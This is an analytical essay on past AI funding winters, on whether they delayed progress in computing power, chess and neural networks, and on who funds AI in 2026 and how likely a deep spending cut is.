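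Navlab, a self-driving vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon, outlived DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls the DARPA-funded Navlab work an important foundation for later developments. The university could probably continue because it aimed to do research rather than pass the next demonstration. Navlab is the least well documented of these cases, and its cost is hard to separate from DARPA's other spending.

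### What disappeared

Lisp machines disappeared from the market, as did most of the companies that sold expert systems, but some of their ideas lasted longer. Later languages such as Java adopted Lisp's automatic memory management, which frees storage that a program no longer uses. AutoCAD, the widely used design program, still used a version of Lisp for scripting in the late 1990s.

Specialized hardware fared badly even in the lines of research that survived. Intel and the start-up Adaptive Solutions developed neural network chips around 1990 with DARPA's help. Ordinary digital chips improved so quickly that they overtook these, as workstations had overtaken Lisp machines.

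Cyc survived in private hands, but its approach did not spread. Most other work on language turned to learning from large collections of text, and by about 1992 statistical methods had become mainstream.

### How the survivors survived

| Research line | Who paid | Name and setting | Practical use by 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical speech recognition | IBM, later also DARPA | Speech recognition, in a company laboratory | Dictation software |
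| Neural networks | DARPA, AT&T, Canadian public bodies, universities | Pattern recognition and machine learning, often outside computer science | Reading checks |
| Bayesian networks | Universities, later DARPA, NASA and Microsoft | AI, in computer science departments | Help features in office software |
| Rule-based software | Customers | "Business logic" and "knowledge-based systems", in companies | Thousands of business systems |
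| Navlab | DARPA | Robotics, in a university | Research vehicles |

Dropping the AI label was common among the surviving lines of research but not essential. Neural network researchers and IBM's speech group worked without it, while Judea Pearl kept it throughout. A new label can protect work from prejudice, but it would not have helped the companies whose expert system shells failed, because it could not have made their products work.

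Moving to other departments mattered most for neural network research, mainly before 1986. Psychologists and engineers had their own reasons to study networks and did not need AI researchers' approval. The other surviving lines of research did not depend on such a move.

Company patrons helped only when their interest in the work lasted. IBM supported Jelinek's group for two decades, partly because success would have helped sell computers. Exxon gave up on speech in less than three years. General Motors invested in Teknowledge, and a group of large firms paid for Cyc, but neither project survived in its original form. A company with a long-term commercial reason to fund research seems to be a better patron than one following a fashion, but there are too few cases to conclude much more.

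Hinton moved to Canada from Carnegie Mellon, one of DARPA's best-funded universities, for political reasons and a fellowship, not because of a funding cut. His move is therefore a weaker example of escape to another country than it first appears. Canada helped his research survive later, by supporting his group after neural networks had gone out of fashion elsewhere.

Low cost probably helped more often, though budgets are rarely available to check this. Pearl's theory needed few resources, and the CIFAR program averaged $1 million a year. A patron can fund such work for a long time without having to defend it in public. Researchers who needed new hardware or large teams of rule-writers had to raise much more money and show results sooner.

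Technologies stayed in use because they were practical, but this did not always sustain research on them. Businesses kept running rule-based systems after investors lost interest. Banks used neural networks from 1996, yet most machine learning researchers preferred other methods for more than a decade afterwards.

Speech recognition is the clearest case of a field protected by its results. It gained money under Schwartz while expert systems lost it. Both had the same manager and drew on the same budget, so a general funding cut cannot explain the difference. But speech recognition was also unusually well suited to testing, because a transcript is easy to score.

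Historians write about all of these examples because they later proved important, which biases the sample. Other groups may have had cheap projects, loyal patrons and new names and still failed, leaving little trace. The cases therefore show how some lines of research survived, but not how often any of these methods works.

### Did the winters delay deep learning?

*Deep learning* means training neural networks with many layers. A popular account holds that the funding shortages known as AI winters delayed its success until the 2010s. Sandusky's article for CIFAR comes close to this account when it connects the skepticism Hinton met with those shortages. CIFAR has some interest in the account, since it makes CIFAR's own support look more important.

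The rise and fall of neural network funding does not match the dates of the AI slumps well. Neural networks lost their funding after 1969, while symbolic AI was gaining money and students, so neural network research had little left to lose in the cuts of 1973 to 1976. When the 1987 slump came, DARPA was about to increase its support for neural networks. The failure of expert systems may even have helped them. Haigh argues that loss of faith in the dominant methods created room for new ideas.

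Neural networks also lacked data and computing power. According to AIhub, a website about AI research, LeCun has said that research on them shrank in the 1990s partly because there was too little training data. Alspector and Dietterich put more weight on computing power. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition competition learned from 1.2 million labeled pictures and ran on graphics processors, chips originally built for video games. By 2020, processors were thousands of times faster than those of the early 1990s. On a machine a thousand times slower, a training run of one week would take about 19 years. More grants for neural networks in 1990 would not have removed the shortage of computing power, because the researchers who worked on them bought only a tiny share of all chips.

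Some delay is still likely. Haigh quotes the journalist Cade Metz on a summer project Hinton started at Microsoft in 2009, in which a professor and two graduate students took only months to match a speech system the company had worked on for more than a decade. If so few people could do that so quickly, others might have done it somewhat earlier had they tried. Most machine learning researchers were not trying, because by then they had spent years on methods with firmer mathematical foundations. Any such delay was therefore due more to their preferences than to the collapse of AI funding in 1987.

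## Did the funding collapses slow technical progress?

During the funding collapses, the surviving data show no clear slowdown in the computing power that AI systems used or in the strength of chess programs. But the data on computing power are too sparse to rule out a delay of a few years, and chess depended less on AI budgets than most of the field did. Work that needed new ideas and trained people probably did slow down, though nobody has measured by how much.

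### Computing power

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while a system learns from data. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated it for 123 milestone systems published since 1952. Where a system's paper gave no figure, they calculated one from the system's design or from the hardware and training time.

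Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months. That is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a single trend to the whole period and report no break in the mid-1970s or around 1990.

That trend rests on only 19 systems in 58 years, so a slump from 1987 to 1993 would contain about two on average. The fit is also loose. The trend accounts for 77 percent of the variation in a quantity that grew almost ten-billion-fold, which implies that a typical system lay about a factor of ten above or below it. At 48 percent a year, a factor of ten is nearly six years of growth, so a slowdown that set progress back two or three years could easily go undetected.

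The individual estimates are also uncertain. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes current figures from the research group Epoch AI, even estimates Epoch marks "confident" may be off by a factor of three. Epoch now tracks more than 3,700 models, but a bigger database helps less with the early decades because obscure old papers are hard to find.

The choice of systems matters as much as their number. The 2022 dataset includes only systems that learned from data, so it leaves out the hand-written rule systems that lost the most after 1987. It also includes only notable systems, so a lean period would appear mainly as a gap between entries, and with so few entries there are gaps anyway.

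Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. Before then it grew only about as fast as computers became cheaper, which suggests that spending per system had changed little. The smooth growth before 2010 is therefore a poor guide to how a funding collapse would affect training compute now.

### Chess and speech

Chess provides a better performance record. The Elo system turns game results into ratings, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, while the computing power they used grew by 38 percent a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated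 with a gain of 242 points.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the slump itself with yearly ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played programs against one another on standard hardware. The table groups the association's year-end leaders by period.

| Years | Best program's rating | Points gained per year | AI funding at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1987 | 1631 to 1923 | 97 | Expert-system boom |
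| 1987–1993 | 1923 to 2235 | 52 | Slump |
| 1993–2000 | 2235 to 2607 | 53 | Few investors |
| 2000–2010 | 2607 to 3227 | 62 | Few investors |
| 2010–2018 | 3227 to 3502 | 34 | Deep learning boom |

The pace of progress hardly changed from 1987 to 2010, and it was slowest during the boom of the 2010s. The gain of 97 points a year before the slump is weak evidence that progress then slowed, because that figure covers only three years and starts from a home chess computer with a 4-megahertz chip.

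Hardware accounts for much of this unevenness. The association tested its leading programs on the same model of PC from 2008 to 2016, which held the ratings back. The biggest jump, about 300 points, came in 2008, when the association adopted that PC and began testing a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equaled four years of ordinary progress and calls the rest of the record very regular.

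The evidence on the 1970s comes mostly from individual chess matches. MacHack, the first program to enter a chess tournament, drew one game and lost four in 1967. In 1978 CHESS 4.7 took one and a half points out of six from David Levy, an international master. Levy won his 1968 bet that no computer would win such a match within ten years, but he had thought no program worth playing until 1977. Chess programs therefore made much of this progress while Britain and DARPA were cutting AI funding.

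Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* rates programs by comparing their moves with those a much stronger program would have chosen. The ratings show "steady progress" between 1978 and 2015, but they rest on few games. The 1978 rating for CHESS 4.7 is 2120, give or take 490 points, so this method could not detect a pause of several years early in the record.

Chess is also a favorable case because its programs improve predictably with faster computers, and many of their makers did not rely on AI grants. IBM paid for Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and other companies sold chess computers to hobbyists. The chess record is good evidence that progress can continue through a slump when computing power drives it, but much weaker evidence about language understanding or common-sense reasoning.

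Speech recognition also advanced through the slump, from IBM's 1984 system to Dragon's dictation program of 1997. In 2011 Apple used the same basic approach for Siri, Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM. These systems faced different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the technology improved. Measuring that would require error rates on the same test throughout the period. DARPA's repeated tests began only in the mid-1980s, so they provide no earlier rate for comparison.

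### Why a cut matters less when computers get cheaper

The chess record partly supports Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion. Thompson and colleagues found that steady improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration took exponentially more computing power. But the price of computing fell exponentially, so chess programs still improved at a steady pace.

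AI budgets had little to do with that fall in price. Businesses, engineers and home users bought most of the world's chips, and their money paid for the next generation. Deep Blue ran on IBM's RS/6000 technology, which NASA also used on its Pathfinder mission to Mars. Regan notes that ordinary hardware and software could play championship-level chess not long after Deep Blue retired.

A simple formula gives the time that falling prices need to make up for a cut. The computing power a laboratory can buy in a year equals its spending times performance per dollar. Suppose its spending falls to a fraction *f* of the old level and stays there, while performance per dollar grows *h*-fold each year. After *t* years the laboratory can buy *f × hᵗ* times as much as before the cut. Purchases regain their old level when that product equals 1, so

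*t = ln(1/f) / ln(h)*

If spending halves, *f* is 0.5, and if performance per dollar doubles every two years, *h* is about 1.41. The laboratory then regains its old level of computing power after two years, even though its budget is still half what it was.

| Spending falls to | Years until purchases regain their old level |
|---|---|
| 75 percent | 0.8 |
| 50 percent | 2.0 |
| 25 percent | 4.0 |
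| 10 percent | 6.7 |

Jacob Schwartz's office at DARPA cut its AI and robotics budget by about a third between 1987 and 1989, while computing performance per dollar would have doubled. If the office had spent that entire budget on computers in each year, it could have bought about 30 percent more computing power in 1989 than in 1987.

The formula measures recovery against the old level, which is an easier test than catching up with where the laboratory would have been. Without the cut, the laboratory whose spending halved would have been buying twice as much computing power after two years. It therefore stays two years behind for as long as its spending stays halved. In chess, where a tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, halving computing power lowers playing strength by about 73 points, which is also about two years of average progress.

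The gap is wider if the budget would otherwise have grown. If the laboratory's spending would have risen 20 percent a year but instead halves and stays flat for six years, the laboratory ends up about 3.4 years behind where it would have been.

The formula also assumes that the money buys only computers. Research grants mostly pay for people, whose cost does not halve every two years. The formula leaves out the ideas those people would have had and the data they would have collected, so it gives only the delay in computing power, and the delay in research may be longer.

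### Was there a compute overhang?

A *compute overhang* is computing power that builds up while something holds development back. If overhangs are large, a slowdown mostly postpones progress, because researchers can catch up quickly afterwards by using the accumulated computing power all at once.

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 blog post, estimates the size of the hardware overhang in chess. It reports 10,000 matches that Stockfish 8, a program released in 2016, played against older programs and slowed-down versions of itself. Limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine simulated the speed of older computers. It still played at Kasparov's level at a simulated speed of 68 million instructions per second, slightly less than the 70 million a good desktop PC could manage in 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

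By this estimate, the better methods in Stockfish were worth ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The author did not run the program on a real 1994 machine and gave it one gigabyte of memory, which hardly any PC had then. But Regan describes a match with a similar result, in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat one that was ten years older and ran on hardware fifty times faster.

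With later methods, a 1994 PC could in principle have played chess like a world champion. More researchers might have found some of those methods sooner, but not all of them, because some depended on better hardware. For example, programmers have recently used large-scale automated testing to set the numbers by which chess programs judge a position, which takes far more computing power than they had in 1994.

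The revival of neural networks in the 2010s partly fits the idea of an overhang. Backpropagation dated from the 1980s, graphics chips had become cheap because people bought them for games, and the web supplied millions of pictures to learn from. When researchers combined these, the computing power used for training rose very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition competition, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. AlphaGo Lee, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, took about 4,000 times as many. At the pre-2010 growth rate, the increase over the 40 months between them would have been less than fourfold. AlphaGo used an exceptional amount of computing power, but even the average growth rate since 2010 would have given about a 140-fold increase.

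The timing fits less well with the idea that the AI winter created this overhang. Sevilla and colleagues trace the use of graphics chips in machine learning to 2005, and in convolutional networks to 2006. Before then, no suitable cheap chips were sitting unused, so the overhang had about five to seven years to build up. It began more than a decade after Symbolics went bankrupt, at a time when most machine learning researchers preferred other methods.

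Several fields also switched to deep networks at about the same time. Between 2009 and early 2012, the leading speech laboratories came to believe in them. Other groups used them to set records in handwriting recognition, language modeling and traffic sign recognition, all before AlexNet. If the switch had depended mainly on the persistence of a few people, the fields would more likely have switched one after another, as those people reached them. The timing suggests that chips and data had only just become good enough, although the groups also read each other's papers.

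Training compute also did not jump when deep learning began. It started growing faster from the level the old trend had reached. A large stock of usable but neglected computing power might have produced a jump, since researchers could have run much bigger systems at once. The biggest change seems to have been how much developers were willing to spend.

### Was progress lost or only postponed?

The best argument that the funding collapses delayed progress is that scarcer grants after 1987 kept out graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Someone who might have begun a doctorate in 1990 could have been running a laboratory by 2000, when only a few groups worked on neural networks. People who never entered the field cannot be hired when funding returns, and machine translation had already been slow to recover after students stopped learning it.

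Suppose a field takes in the same number of researchers every year, each of whom works for 30 years, and a slump then halves the intake for six years. The field would miss three years' worth of recruits and shrink by at most 10 percent. The missing people would have done as much work as the whole field normally does in three years, but that loss would be spread over more than three decades. If the intake stayed halved for twenty years, the field would lose ten years' work and be a third smaller by the end of the slump.

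A field that loses a tenth of its researchers may lose less than a tenth of its discoveries. Several groups arrived at ideas like backpropagation at about the same time, so if one group had been missing, another would probably have found the idea. Some of the people who never joined AI must have gone into other parts of computing and helped build the chips, databases and web services that AI later relied on.

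The smaller field may also have been more inventive. When conference attendance recovered in the early 2010s, AI researchers were meeting at about a dozen specialized conferences instead of two general ones. At MIT, Rodney Brooks argued that robots should react directly to their surroundings instead of first building a model of them. The company he founded with his students had sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners by the early 2000s. But artificial life, which tried to create evolving programs, excited people in the early 1990s and then faded as a field. Haigh recalls a 1994 interview in which David Brée, a professor at Manchester, called AI mostly "thrashing around" and counted perhaps three areas of success, the latest of them neural networks.

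How much these losses delayed the technology depends on how much of its progress came from new methods. In chess, Thompson and colleagues find that computing power accounts for 88 percent of the variation in playing strength, but the remaining 12 percent understates the contribution of better methods. Programs and computers improved in the same years, so a statistical fit can attribute to computers some gains that came from better programs. If better methods were worth a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power, they contributed about as much as two decades of such growth.

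If new methods supplied between 12 and 50 percent of progress, and a slump halved their contribution for six years, the delay would be about 4 to 18 months. If progress depended entirely on new methods, as it may have done in some work on reasoning, the delay would be three years. Halving the contribution for twenty years would cause a delay of up to ten years, but a twenty-year slump is probably too pessimistic an assumption, since DARPA restored its AI budget after about three years and some lines of research gained money during the slump.

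Nobody can check these assumptions properly, because we cannot observe what would have happened if funding had continued. Comparing areas of AI does not solve this problem. DARPA gave more to speech recognition than to expert systems partly because speech recognition was already improving, so its better results afterwards may have had little to do with the money. Similarly, funders cut support for AI as a whole because progress had disappointed them, so slow progress after a cut may have been a continuation of the slowdown that led to it.

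A smooth trend in training compute doesn't show whether the funding cuts slowed progress, since growth might have been faster without them. For compute, the question has lost most of its importance, because by 2012 the leading systems were already far enough above the old trend to have made up any shortfall from the slump. There is no comparable data series for ideas, and an idea that someone failed to have in 1995 can't be identified unless somebody else had it later.

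## Who pays for AI now, and what would make the money stop?

Five American technology companies now pay for most of the equipment that AI runs on, using profits from their other businesses and a growing amount of borrowed money. Companies that make AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, also take in tens of billions of dollars a year from customers, income that AI researchers of the 1970s never had. This funding could shrink if customers stopped increasing their spending, lenders withdrew, or shareholders demanded cuts. Share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but by 4 December none of the five companies appeared to have cut its spending plans.

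### Five companies and their lenders

Most of the money goes to *capital expenditure* (spending on long-lasting assets), mainly data centers and the chips inside them. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the five companies' total for 2026 at up to $828 billion.

| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
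| Alphabet, the owner of Google | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta, the owner of Facebook | up to $145 billion |
| The fifth company, presumably Oracle | about $88 billion |

The last figure is the total minus the first four. Some of this money pays for ordinary cloud services and warehouses, so the table overstates AI spending.

TrendForce, a market research firm, counts nine companies, including the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. According to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), TrendForce expected the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106 percent more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

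The five American companies have also committed to future spending. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) uses a Bloomberg count that includes data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The total equals about three and a half years of spending at the 2026 rate, but the leases spread part of it over decades. Signed contracts are harder to drop than plans, though companies can still cancel some orders for chips that have not arrived.

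Building AI infrastructure has become so expensive that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more than their businesses bring in. They must cover the gap by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling shares. Huxiu's study of 914 AI companies estimates AI-related bond issues at more than $680 billion.

Lenders have already become more cautious. The investor Michael Parekh reports in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026) that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. The five companies' capital spending averages about $69 billion a month, so June's borrowing would have covered all of it and September's only a third, though other companies did some of the borrowing. Bond sales vary a great deal from month to month, so two months cannot establish a trend.

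Higher interest rates alone probably would not stop the largest companies from spending. One extra percentage point on $680 billion of bonds costs $6.8 billion a year, less than 1 percent of what the five spend on capital projects. Weaker borrowers are more exposed. The lenders Parekh describes were pulling back mainly from Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and *neoclouds*, young companies that rent out AI chips.

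### Customers, share buyers and governments

At the end of November, OpenAI had about $50 billion in annualized revenue, an estimate of a year's income based on recent sales. OpenAI calculates it by combining current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Revenue grew 50 percent between the second and third quarters, but the annualized figure had barely changed in the previous two months and was about 20 percent below the company's target.

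Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's finances, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. That implies OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion. Landymore gives OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss as $13.5 billion. If both figures describe the same quarter, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue.

Investors cover the gap between OpenAI's revenue and its spending. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. It lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. At the 2026 rate, the full $20 billion would last just over five months.

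Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record. That is more than half of the $145 billion that private investors put into all AI companies in 2021. But a company can hold an initial offering only once, and OpenAI hopes to hold its own in the first half of 2027, when investors may be less willing to invest.

Governments pay too, although their share is hard to measure. According to Huxiu's study, Stanford University's annual AI Index puts China's share of the world's private AI investment in 2025 at just 3.6 percent. The Chinese data firm IT Juzi counted about ¥150 billion of AI funding in China that year, and ¥308 billion in the first half of 2026. Much of the gap between the two sources comes from national and local government funds, which the Index mostly leaves out. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments,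 have also put very large sums into AI companies since 2025.

Adding these sources together would count some dollars several times. An investor puts money into OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. The same dollar appears as investment, revenue and capital spending, and if the investor withdraws, all three can fall.

### Is the money more concentrated than in the 1970s?

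ARPA, the dominant American funder of AI in the 1960s and 1970s, could at its height have halved worldwide AI spending by withdrawing. No single company could do that today. If Amazon stopped building altogether, the five companies' combined capital spending would fall by 27 percent. Halving it would require both Amazon and Alphabet to stop completely.

If AI income fell, these companies would also still have income from advertising, shopping and software. The writer Benjamin Todd made this point when he argued that AI shares could crash without investment falling much. He later said the argument had weakened, because the companies now spend far more relative to their revenue and borrow more of the money.

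Having many funders protects AI only if they decide independently. AI's many funders in 1987 did not, and they lost faith at the same time. Today's funders are also linked. Nvidia both supplies and invests in AI companies, and Huxiu reports that OpenAI's difficulties have put pressure on two of its backers, Nvidia and Oracle. A setback at one large customer would therefore affect several funders at once.

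The evidence that customers want AI is broader than in 1987, when most of it came from a few showcase systems such as XCON. ChatGPT alone had more than 100 million paying users by early December 2026. But customers would have to spend much more to justify the data centers that companies have already ordered.

### Money has already left parts of AI

Private AI investment has fallen once since 2021, from $145.4 billion that year to $104.3 billion in 2023. That was a 28 percent drop, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in Huxiu's study. Investment then rose to $344.7 billion in 2025, more than three times the 2023 level. These figures leave out what large companies spend on their own data centers.

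Huxiu blames the fall on rising interest rates, a slump in technology shares and the end of a boom in companies going public by merging with listed shell companies. None of these reflected on AI research itself, as ALPAC's report and the failure of expert systems did. The recovery also began quickly, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

Some kinds of AI lost far more than you would expect from the total. Huxiu's researchers added up 1,742 funding rounds and valuations by type of company, in 2025 dollars.

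| Kind of AI company | Peak year | Fall in funding |
|---|---|---|
| Business software and office automation | 2021 | 86 percent |
| Self-driving vehicles | 2021 | 85 percent |
| Medicine | 2021 | 75 percent |
| Computer vision | 2020 | 67 percent |

The self-driving figure compares 2021 with 2023, while the business software figure compares the peak with the average of the next two years. In 14 of the 84 cases where Huxiu could compare one year with the next, a type of AI company lost more than half its funding. The largest annual fall in total private investment since at least 2013 was 22 percent, in 2022.

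The total held up partly because other kinds of AI gained money. Companies building *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems of their time, raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $18 billion in 2023. Funding for self-driving fell by $9.4 billion between 2021 and 2023. These totals don't show whether the same investors moved from one to the other, and some of the new money probably came from investors who had never backed a self-driving company.

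Funding for self-driving companies later recovered, reaching $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with $11.1 billion in 2021, but it was concentrated in fewer companies. Cruise, the largest recipient from 2016 to 2021, received 23 percent of the funding in those years, whereas Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has received 68 percent since 2024.

Moving money from one kind of AI to another would help less now. In the first eleven months of 2026, frontier-model companies raised $294 billion, AI chip companies $15 billion and drug-discovery companies $9 billion. AI companies also received 83 percent of all American venture capital, up from 35 percent in 2021. If investors lost faith in frontier models, no other kind of AI is large enough to absorb much of that money, and some of the others depend on the same models.

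### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Nvidia's share price fell 47.5 percent between its record high on 6 October 2026 and 20 November, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. The drop cost its shareholders more than $2.5 trillion. Over the same weeks, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9 percent and the broader S&P 500 fell 11.6 percent.

Investors had several reasons to sell, and only some concerned AI's prospects. They doubted that spending on data centers could continue, and credit was becoming harder to get. In the American elections on 3 November, voters in many places backed limits on new data centers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his private life, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company's accounts.

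Investors seem to have worried most about companies that sell equipment. On 5 November, two days after the elections, shares in the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia fell 17.3 and 9.3 percent, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell between 2 and 4 percent (Stanciuc 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). A cut in spending on chips would hurt Nvidia directly but leave its customers with more cash.

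Stocks quickly recovered some of their losses. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and the Nasdaq was up 6.9 percent late that afternoon, according to Dow Jones' *AI Stocks Surge After Huang Returns to Nvidia* (2026). Because the market rose so much when one executive returned, the earlier fall is hard to interpret as investors' judgment on AI. On 1 December, Nvidia and the S&P 500 were still below their records, by about 34 percent and 5.3 percent respectively, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

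Shares fell again on 4 December after the news about OpenAI's revenue. Nvidia lost 7.81 percent, and Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). Nvidia had other troubles that day, including a report that it would file its quarterly accounts late. The Nasdaq closed about 12 percent below its October record. Anthropic's shares, however, were about 45 percent above their original price (Forlini, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, 2026). Investors seem to have doubted AI companies as a group while still favoring some over others.

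### Share prices and spending

A fall in share prices matters most for companies that need to raise money, because they must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and lenders may take the fall as a warning. This applies to OpenAI and the neoclouds, and to a lesser extent Oracle. The fall does not directly reduce anyone's budget, so Microsoft can buy as many chips after a bad day on the stock market as before it.

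Orders for equipment had not fallen by late November. Nvidia raised its 2027 revenue forecast the same week its shares fell fastest. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) found on 12 November that stock market analysts were trimming their AI spending forecasts, while companies renting out chips said they had customers lined up for years. Both can be true because the analysts had been expecting enormous growth.

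Shareholders may still push the largest companies to spend less. In November, Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers who together handle $461 billion. John (2026), in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, reports that a record 38 percent thought companies were investing too much. In the same survey, 52 percent expected at least one *hyperscaler*, a very large cloud computing company, to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

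Only 16 percent of the fund managers surveyed wanted companies in general to invest more, the lowest share since May 2020, according to HedgeCo's *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). They most often named hyperscalers' bonds as the likeliest place for a credit crisis to begin. But they were keeping very little cash and held slightly more technology stock than their benchmarks, so they were less frightened than their answers suggest.

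The 52 percent does not mean that a serious cut is more likely than not, because one company of the five could satisfy the question by trimming its plan by a tenth while total spending still grew. Even skeptical forecasters, before the sell-off, expected spending to grow more slowly rather than fall. In July the bank UBS expected hyperscalers' capital spending to grow by 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. TrendForce's October forecast implies growth of more than 57 percent in 2027 alone, though for a slightly different group of companies.

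### How likely is a deep cut?

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) draws on Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. About 200 of these had a boom that, like AI's, required building something physical, such as bicycle factories in the 1890s or nuclear power plants in the 1970s. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak.

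The choice of cases matters more than chance for the three-in-four figure. Historians remember dramatic busts, and a technology that grew steadily may never have counted as a boom. With about 200 cases, chance alone could shift the figure by some six percentage points either way. The figure also describes share prices and sets no time limit for a bust, so it doesn't indicate when one would come or how much construction would stop.

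Warren and Gildea find that, as in past busts, investors can buy shares in companies whose only business is AI, and outsiders, many of them lenders, are paying for much of the construction. But unlike past builders, today's AI builders have not gotten ahead of their paying customers. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service.

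That estimate is consistent with the huge gap between capital spending and sales because it spreads the cost of each data center over the years it will be used and leaves out those still under construction. With the data centers due over the next two years, the yearly cost is set to rise to nearly four times today's. To cover it, revenue would have to grow by 64 percent a year, or about 2.7-fold in total. If revenue doubled in two years, it would cover about three-quarters of the cost, and if it stayed flat, little more than a third.

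OpenAI's two months without growth are therefore a more worrying sign than the fall in Nvidia's shares. But OpenAI is only one company, and Anthropic and Google may have taken some of the customers it expected. If so, the industry's revenue could still be growing quickly.

The person who proposed defining an AI winter as a halving of yearly global investment estimated in 2023 that there was a 5 percent chance of one by 2030. Their reasons were that AI systems were already impressive and that people would pay for them. This personal judgment was partly a reply to William Eden, who had predicted a winter because he thought AI was unreliable, would soon stop improving and would not make much profit.

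Eden has mostly been wrong so far. OpenAI reportedly expected $1 billion of revenue in 2024, and its annualized revenue is now fifty times that. But chatbots were also forecast to become profitable within a year or two, and OpenAI is still losing money heavily.

Funding could also halve more easily now. In 2023, a halving would have come on top of a 28 percent fall. Today, halving the $957 billion that TrendForce expects nine companies to spend in 2026 would leave about $479 billion, slightly more than they spent in 2025. Halving private investment from its 2025 level would leave $172 billion, still above the 2021 peak. A fall that meets the definition could therefore undo only one or two years of growth, and would not be much of a winter unless it lasted.

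A rough calculation suggests that 5 percent is now too low. If a bust has an even chance of arriving by 2030, and between one in five and one in two such busts halve yearly investment, the chance of a halving is 10 to 25 percent. Both inputs are guesses. The even chance is lower than the three-in-four base rate because that rate has no deadline, and nobody has published how often a fall in share prices leads to a halving of construction.

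### What a halved budget would do to computing power

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the latter rate, the computing power sold each quarter would be more than six times today's level in two years.

If performance per dollar doubles every two years, better chips supply about 41 percent growth a year, and spending has to grow 77 percent a year to supply the rest. Spending therefore matters far more than it did in 1987. The table compares four possible spending paths over the next two years, with today's level set at 1.

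| What buyers do | Computing power sold per year, after two years | Computing power in use, after two years | Amount in use as a share of the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 6.3 | 6.3 | 100 percent |
| Halve spending, then resume the old growth at once | 3.1 | 3.6 | 58 percent |
| Hold spending at today's level | 2.0 | 3.6 | 58 percent |
| Halve spending and keep it there | 1.0 | 2.3 | 37 percent |

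After a lasting cut, chip sales return to today's level in two years, as the earlier recovery-time formula predicts, but they are then only 16 percent of what they would have been without the cut. The total in use is less affected because the old chips keep running. It more than doubles over those two years but ends about 13 months behind its previous path. These figures assume that sales grew 2.5-fold every year before the cut and that no chips wear out during the two years.

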